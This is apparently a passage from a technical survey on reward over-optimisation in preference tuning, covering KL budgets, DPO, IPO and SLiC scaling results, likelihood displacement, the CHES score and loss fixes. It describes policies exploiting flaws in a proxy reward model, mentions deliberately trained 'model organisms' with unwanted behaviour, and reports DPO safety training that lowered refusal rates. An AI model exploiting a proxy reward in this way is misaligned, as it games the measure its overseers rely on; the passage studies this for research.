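An answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of the initial model's answers is selected if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. It could be any of the $n$ draws, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$, and its log-ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Among selected answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the KL, which is the average log-ratio, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

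For best-of-16, the KL is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The formula assumes the draws practically never repeat or tie. If a model gave the same answer every time, the true KL would be zero for any n.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in probabilities, so its square root behaves more like a distance. For example, the earlier reference model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Moving 0.03 of the probability from A to B produces a reverse KL of 0.0028 nats, and moving 0.06 produces 0.0109, almost four times as much. Anthropic had already found in its early RLHF experiments that reward was roughly linear in $d$, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning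 for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

Two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its value at the start:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the reward rises and $b$ sets how soon it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes.

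Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to a KL of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ under both methods, so gold reward peaked higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers that are unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold reward but, under simple assumptions, could not reverse it.

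Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise gold reward, and also far more to lower it. Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the initial model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

In runs with different KL penalties, policies at the same KL had the same gold reward. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

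### The same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether quality still falls at high KL. They compared DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which apply different loss functions to the same margin $z$:

| Objective | Loss | At z = 0 | At z = 1 | At z = 3 |
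|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-z)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but by less and less. The SLiC loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises when the margin exceeds 1. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 10 nats. The definition of IPO's beta varies, however, and *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives a version of the IPO loss that reaches its minimum at 5 nats for the same beta.

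Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with each objective at seven values of beta, for 63 combinations in all. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset, and they used the win rate in place of gold reward. With 256 posts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the trends are more reliable than any single run.

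Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, under all three objectives. Many runs with a low beta did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept climbing. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings, and its quality began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with IPO.

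IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other two objectives at the same beta, possibly because its loss penalises margins above 1. SLiC's loss gives no incentive to increase margins beyond 1 but doesn't penalise them, and SLiC performed much like DPO, so IPO's penalty may explain the difference.

The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support using $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ rather than KL as the scale, but don't favour either formula over the other. Win rates showed the same rise and fall when plotted against an approximate forward KL, and when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on dialogue preferences.

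### Training loss and answer quality

Rafailov and colleagues found that the training loss barely predicted which checkpoints wrote better summaries. For DPO and SLiC, the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was no better a predictor. For IPO, this share was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and there was no relation among models of the same size.

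Part of the trouble with the loss is arithmetic. Kruzhilov points out that DPO's loss depends on beta and the difference between the two log-ratios only through their product. Halving beta while doubling the learning rate can therefore leave the loss curve almost unchanged, even though the log-ratio difference doubles. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset in two such ways:

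- a beta of 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001
- a beta of 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005

The validation losses were nearly identical, but KL differed by a factor of about 3 and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, the same construction produced a tenfold difference in KL.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted runs with seven betas together, so this effect could have hidden some relation between loss and quality. The effect can't explain their result for ranking accuracy, because multiplying both implicit rewards by the same positive beta doesn't change which one is larger.

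### Response length and the log-ratio

Over-optimisation often involves length, since people and reward models tend to prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of a response's log-ratio its length alone could account for. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from each trained policy and fitted

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

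Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ is a fitted number of nats per token, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The statistic of interest is $R^2$, the share of the variation in log-ratios that length explains.

Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two, and more for policies held close to the reference model than for policies that had moved far from it. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

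A positive $\gamma$ is weak evidence for that reading by itself. The average log-ratio on the policy's own samples is positive after any drift, so if the drift is spread evenly over tokens, longer answers have larger log-ratios even when tuning has given the policy no preference for length. The same effect could account for some of the $R^2$. The difference between model sizes is harder to explain this way.

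Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss improved length-corrected win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model but did not prevent over-optimisation. Quality still fell at high KL, possibly faster than without the penalty. Among policies that stayed close to the reference model, standard DPO did better than the length-penalised version.

### How much KL the preference data can support

More preference data makes the proxy better, which lets the policy move further before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a formula from a simplified model.

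In the model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The policy learns about rewards only from $M$ comparisons, and its average KL from a reference model that knows nothing of the rewards may not exceed $K$. Its expected gain in reward then satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

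The bound combines a limit from KL with a limit from the data. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by $g$ takes at least $g^2/2s^2$ nats, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about any other response. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

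Best-of-16 sampling comes close to the first limit. At its KL of 1.84 nats, the limit is $1.92s$, and a perfect judge choosing the best of 16 normal draws would gain $1.77s$ on average.

The theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats. Because $p$ is hard to measure, the formula gives the budget's rate of growth but not its size for a particular dataset. The bound also levels off where real gold reward can fall, so it shows where further drift stops being useful but doesn't predict how much harm that drift does.

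Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies.

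Two features of the experiment limit its use for setting a KL budget. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the data became more varied as it grew. They also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of KL-penalised training, instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget suited to best-of-n may be too tight for a trained policy.

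### Ranking objectives by the KL they reach

If too much drift damages answers, an objective that ends at a low KL may seem safer. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses KL in this way, as a measure of stability, when comparing DPO and IPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and two methods it introduces.

KTO trains on individual responses labelled good or bad, rather than on pairs. The loss is $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(h-z_0)]$ for a good response and $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(z_0-h)]$ for a bad one, where $h$ is the response's implicit reward and $z_0$ is a reference point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer emphasise one kind of label. Training pushes $h$ above $z_0$ for good responses and below it for bad ones. The gradient is largest when $h$ equals $z_0$ and nearly zero when they are far apart, so responses whose implicit reward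 is already very high or very low have little effect on training.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes $z_0$ as a KL reference point. But Liu and colleagues compute it from average log-ratios on the chosen responses in each batch, so it does not estimate reverse KL.

Their new methods, P²O and PKTO, modify DPO and KTO respectively. Both limit how far a response's probability can move from a recent snapshot of the policy, and both add a penalty for drift from the reference model. The stability test used GPT-2, a model with about 120 million parameters, with 400 training pairs and 100 evaluation pairs from a dialogue dataset:

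| Objective | KL per token (nats) | Pairs ranked correctly | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKTO | 0.409 | 59.3% | 0.343 |
| IPO | 0.865 | 48.7% | −0.071 |
| P²O | 0.871 | 54.7% | 0.459 |
| DPO | 1.125 | 56.0% | 0.329 |
| KTO | 2.764 | 52.7% | 0.396 |

IPO has the second-lowest KL, at 0.865 nats per token, but it ranked fewer pairs correctly than guessing would, and its average margin is negative. P²O has almost exactly the same KL and the largest margin in the table.

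The accuracy figures are too uncertain to support a ranking either. With 100 evaluation pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so even PKTO's 59.3% is less than two standard errors above chance. Elsewhere in the same paper, KTO's accuracy for this model and dataset is 59% and P²O's is 62%. The KL comparison isn't fair because, of the five methods, only P²O and PKTO have an explicit drift penalty.

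KL did reveal outright failure when Liu and colleagues removed the snapshot limit from P²O. It rose from about 0.8 to about 61, and accuracy fell to roughly 48%. The average margin grew to about 3.7, so someone watching only the margin would have thought training was going well.

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal, while other changes raise KL without affecting the reward. The second effect seems to explain IPO's result on GPT-2.

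The KL that an objective reaches also depends on its settings, and not always in the expected direction. Kruzhilov trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at several betas. Lowering beta is usually expected to raise KL, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.002 did raise KL from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token. But at a beta of 0.0005, the policy hardly moved from the reference model.

The cause is that beta also multiplies the gradient. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the strength of the push on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at $\beta/2$. Suppose that training effectively stops once the push falls below some small threshold $\tau$. Then the log-ratio difference ends at

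$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For betas below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start to have any effect. Above $2\tau$, the final difference rises with beta, peaks at about $4.6\tau$, and then declines. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006 in these runs, so the peak is near a beta of 0.003. The runs used plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update, hide the effect except at very small betas.

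It is fairer to vary each method's settings and compare answer quality at the same KL. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used reward-KL curves as its main metric, and found that DPO with newly collected preference data beat DPO on a fixed dataset. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for PPO and for a new algorithm, and the two curves were almost the same. These comparisons make sense because the methods share one KL-penalised objective, but comparisons at equal KL can mislead when methods use KL differently. In the 2022 experiments, best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning at a low KL, but reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold reward.

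Quality rankings can also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, made a much larger comparison of about 240 runs, judging the methods by accuracy. The preference pairs came from Qwen 2.5 models' own answers to grade-school mathematics problems:

| Objective | Accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
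| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from last to first, partly because the test required an exact answer format and the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model followed it unusually well. Li also tested 19 alternatives to standard DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. A ranking from one small GPT-2 experiment is therefore poor evidence about larger models, whether it ranks methods by KL or accuracy.

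*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether a KL constraint explains why DPO preserved its model organisms' other knowledge better than SFT did. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted behaviour in order to study it. The researchers suspected that DPO's advantage came from its implicit tie to the reference model, so they added a reverse-KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to SFT. The penalty helped to instil the intended behaviour reliably, but it did not measurably improve the models' retained abilities or how natural they seemed. It therefore did not reproduce DPO's advantage, although with few successful runs the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

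## Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

DPO can reduce the loss on a preference pair while making the response people preferred less likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −52 before DPO, and −60 and −90 after. With the starting model as the reference, the log-ratios are −10 and −38. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 2.8, so the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

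The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it allows the log-probabilities of both responses to fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this on Pythia-410M, where both can drop once DPO begins, even as the model gets better at separating the two responses. Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Some have found that it can undo the behaviour that training was meant to teach, while others argue that some fall is expected even when training goes well.

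### How one update can lower both responses

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what a single gradient step does to one pair. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $w$ the pair's weight, which is $\beta\,\sigma$ of minus the margin. Written for log-probabilities, their result for a small step is

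$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) = \eta w\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) = \eta w\left(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

The term $\|g^+\|^2$ measures how much pushing the chosen response up raises its likelihood. The dot product measures how much pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one, and it is large when the same parameters control both responses. The chosen response becomes less likely when the dot product is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$.

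If $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$, their dot product is 2, $\|g^+\|^2$ is 1 and $\|g^-\|^2$ is 5. In units of $\eta w$, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3, so the gap between them widens by 2. The gap cannot shrink in such a step, because its change is proportional to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. Jian and colleagues state a similar guarantee for probabilities, but it holds only for log-probabilities. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the chosen response can easily lose more than 0.001, which is the most the rejected one can lose, and the difference between their probabilities then shrinks.

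The chosen response can become less likely only if $g^-$ is also longer than $g^+$, since otherwise the dot product can't exceed $\|g^+\|^2$. Jian and colleagues therefore add a penalty for pairs in which the rejected response has the longer gradient, and combine it with SFT in one nested optimisation problem. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO, the likelihood of the chosen response rose slowly and then declined, and its bracketed term went from positive to negative, as the formula predicts.

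The formula covers one pair in isolation. In a real batch, training on the other pairs also changes the probability of the chosen response. It can lower that probability further, most obviously when the same text is the rejected response to another prompt.

### Likelihood displacement in one-token answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its usual name. Likelihood displacement occurs when training has reduced the preference loss but the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower than before training:

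$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

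Earlier papers had attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing most of these factors. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the answer was a single token. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with a beta of 0.1. They did ten runs for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

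| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |
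| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These falls can be between any two training steps, so the higher probability is often a peak reached during DPO rather than the starting value. Other tables in the same paper list the tokens that had gained most after 5, 25 and 100 steps. In four of the six pairs, the chosen token finished well above its starting probability on average. On Gemma-2B, for example, "No" ended 0.84 higher than it began. So at most two of the six pairs show displacement over the whole run by the before-and-after definition.

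The shifts to opposite meanings were also brief. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" gained 0.40 within five steps, in all eight of the runs they kept. By step 25, the token that gained the most was "no" with a leading space, which means the same as the chosen token. At steps 25 and 100, none of the models had a token of opposite meaning among its three largest gains.

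The experiment shows that a large fall can happen with few examples and short answers. It can also happen without an SFT stage, since runs without one produced falls of between 0.10 and 0.99. The falls were mostly smaller with IPO, though one reached 0.87.

### Embedding geometry and the CHES score

To explain these falls, Razin and colleagues looked at how a language model computes its scores. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and the token's score before the softmax is the dot product of the two. For a pair of one-token responses, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Any other token's log-probability then changes in proportion to

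$$W_z \cdot \left(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\right) + \text{a term that is the same for all such tokens}$$

Subtracting the rejected token's vector from the chosen token's removes what the two have in common, and what is left may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning. Suppose the first coordinate measures how negative a word is, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ along (−0.5, 0.5), which is a less negative direction because "Never" is the more negative word. The score of "Never" falls by 1 and that of "No" by 0.5, while the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5.

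Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the chosen token back up. Displacement occurs only when the geometry outweighs this push.

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a formula in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient. They found that the coefficients were mostly positive in real models, and set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

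$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the response's $k$th token. The score has the same form as the condition on gradients above, a dot product between vectors for the two responses minus the squared length of the chosen response's vector. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The score takes less computation than gradients because one forward pass over the data is enough to score every pair before training starts.

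To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a group with a higher score always showed more displacement than one with a lower score, for all three models. Groups with high scores showed severe displacement, while in groups with low scores the chosen responses became more likely.

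Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test: the dot product of the final hidden embeddings, and edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Edit distance can still matter in special cases. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used pairs that differed by a single noun phrase or marker token. It used APO-zero instead of DPO because near-identical pairs are a known cause of displacement. APO-zero is a loss that separately rewards a higher log-ratio for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response.

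Some of CHES's success may come from length. Pairs with high scores tended to have a longer rejected response, because nearly all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. Comparing CHES with the difference in length alone would show how much the embeddings add. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues normalized the score for length, dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

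### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The paper's most serious result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more often. They sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

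DPO reduced the loss, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Helpfulness was not part of the training, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. For those prompts, DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one. Pairs of two refusals or of two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on only one of these two kinds also lowered refusal rates. Razin and colleagues trained fairly aggressively, using the largest learning rate they tried that still reduced the loss.

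Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$, to the DPO loss, where $\lambda$ sets the term's strength. Both prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more, even though they had tuned $\lambda$ for the highest refusal rate.

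The SFT term adds $\eta\lambda\|g^+\|^2$ to the change in the chosen response's log-probability. In the earlier two-vector example with a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight starts at 0.05, so any $\lambda$ above 0.05 stops the fall. The pair's weight shrinks as the margin grows while the SFT term's coefficient stays fixed, so late in training the objective resembles ordinary SFT on the chosen responses. The term also doesn't remove the uninformative pairs, which may be why filtering did better here.

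However, filtering kept only 5% of a training set of about 370 prompts, which is fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the drop back. Training on so few pairs also involves far fewer updates, which limits displacement by itself, though it wouldn't explain why refusals increased. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering by CHES helps in general instruction-following, and they say that DPO often works well there without it.

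A third dataset, with human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from many different models, produced no displacement. But that run used one-fifth the learning rate, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the different result.

### When a fall in chosen log-probability is expected

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues argue that falling chosen log-probabilities need not be a problem. When the reference model was trained by SFT on the chosen responses, the average log-ratio on those responses is roughly minus the forward KL, so it should fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their Pythia runs, win rates rose and then declined as this KL grew, from which they conclude that decreasing likelihoods are "even necessary for improvement". The plots show that moderate falls accompanied improvement in these runs. Showing that the falls are necessary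 would also require runs that tried to improve the answers while keeping the chosen log-probabilities from falling.

The argument assumes that the chosen responses are a representative sample from the reference model. In the earlier three-token example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the chosen responses are a representative sample, their average log-ratio is −0.208, even though the policy has more than doubled the probability of B. If they are all B, the average is +0.916. Developers often start DPO from a model that has never been trained on the chosen responses, or take those responses from other models. In these cases the average log-ratio can differ greatly from minus the forward KL, so the argument gives no reason to expect the chosen responses to become less likely.

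Pairs sampled from the reference model, like those in the refusal experiment, are an intermediate case. Each chosen response is the better of two samples, so the average log-ratio of chosen responses can be slightly positive. On prompts outside the training set, it can't exceed the KL between best-of-two sampling and the reference model, which is $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 0.19 nats per response. The average can easily be negative if the policy moves much further from the reference model than best-of-two sampling does. On the training prompts, a policy can exceed the limit by memorising particular responses.

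A negative average is therefore poor evidence of damage without some other measurement, such as the refusal rate, which showed the damage in the refusal experiment. The size of the fall still matters. If the assumption holds and the chosen responses have lost 10 nats on average, the forward KL is about 10 nats per response, and the policy has moved far from the reference model.

The same paper by Rafailov and colleagues also shows that a low loss doesn't prevent preferred responses from becoming unlikely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the dataset contains two contradictory pairs, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the second to the first. Any policy that keeps those two equally likely minimises the DPO loss. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimise it, and so do 0.005, 0.005 and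 0.99, even though the dataset contains no comparison involving the third response. Rafailov and colleagues also ran SFT on a small recurrent network with one sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences lost probability and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. A related proposal, the squeezing effect, is that lowering the probability of unlikely responses moves that probability to the model's most likely output.

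### Likelihood over-optimisation

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that keep chosen log-probabilities high write better answers, as they should if a fall were harmful in itself. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, with six settings of each. At regular intervals they recorded the average log-probability per token on held-out chosen responses, without subtracting the reference model's. They also had the models answer 433 varied prompts. A reward model scored each answer and one from a competitor such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they converted the difference into a win probability.

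Models that gave the chosen answers intermediate log-probabilities produced the best answers. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fitted the relation between chosen log-probability and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. A large gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities didn't guarantee good answers. In DPO and IPO runs, very large gaps often accompanied a decline in answer quality after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues call this pattern likelihood over-optimisation.

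The study also found that models with higher chosen log-probabilities did better on two tests of factual questions but wrote less varied answers. Answer length did not correlate significantly with chosen log-probability, so length doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

These results suggest that adding an SFT term to DPO does not always help. Shi and colleagues tested the term at three betas and four strengths. It had little effect on win probability when it barely changed the chosen log-probabilities, and when it raised them, it could raise them too far. The SFT term is therefore best seen as a way to control the chosen log-probabilities, whose best level depends on the task. Keeping them from falling helped in the refusal experiment, where the model had to keep giving one kind of answer.

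Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the chosen log-probabilities have fallen too far. The first is falling entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, which means that probability is spread less evenly among them. In DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose early in training and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. They suggest that by then the model had begun to favour other tokens over those in the chosen responses. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens. This happened in hinge-loss runs while entropy kept rising, so the model increasingly chose unlikely tokens. Shi and colleagues propose stopping runs early when either sign appears, but they identified the signs by comparing curves after training and don't report testing this rule.

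### Objectives that limit the fall

Since 2024, several papers have proposed changes to the DPO loss to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely. The problem also occurs in models that process images as well as text, and *ACPO* (2026) uses asymmetric constraints to counter it in these models.

One of the simplest changes comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

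$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The factor weakens the push against the rejected response, which reduces the side effect of that push on the chosen one. In the two-vector example, the first update changes the chosen log-probability by $1 - 2f$ and the rejected one by $2 - 5f$, in the same units as before. With $f = 1$, which is ordinary DPO, the changes are −1 and −3, and the gap grows by 2. With $f = 0.5$, they are 0 and −0.5, so the chosen log-probability doesn't change, but the gap grows by only 0.5.

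Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a single step whenever the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they found that lowering $f$ would make the chosen response more likely than DPO would for 71% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked, and would reduce the margin for 82%. Full training runs followed the same pattern. Smaller values of $f$ gave higher chosen log-probabilities but ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly, while values of 0.9 and 0.95 raised the chosen log-probabilities with almost no loss in ranking accuracy. A value of 1.05 had the opposite effect, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

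There is less evidence that answers improve. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some of which varied $f$ during training, and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. Seven settings beat DPO on Llama 3, and three beat it on Qwen 2. The best Llama 3 score was 6.74, compared with 6.51 for DPO, a small difference for the best of 16 attempts. But several settings matched DPO while keeping the log-probabilities of chosen answers higher, which suggests that answers can improve without those log-probabilities falling as far as they do in DPO.

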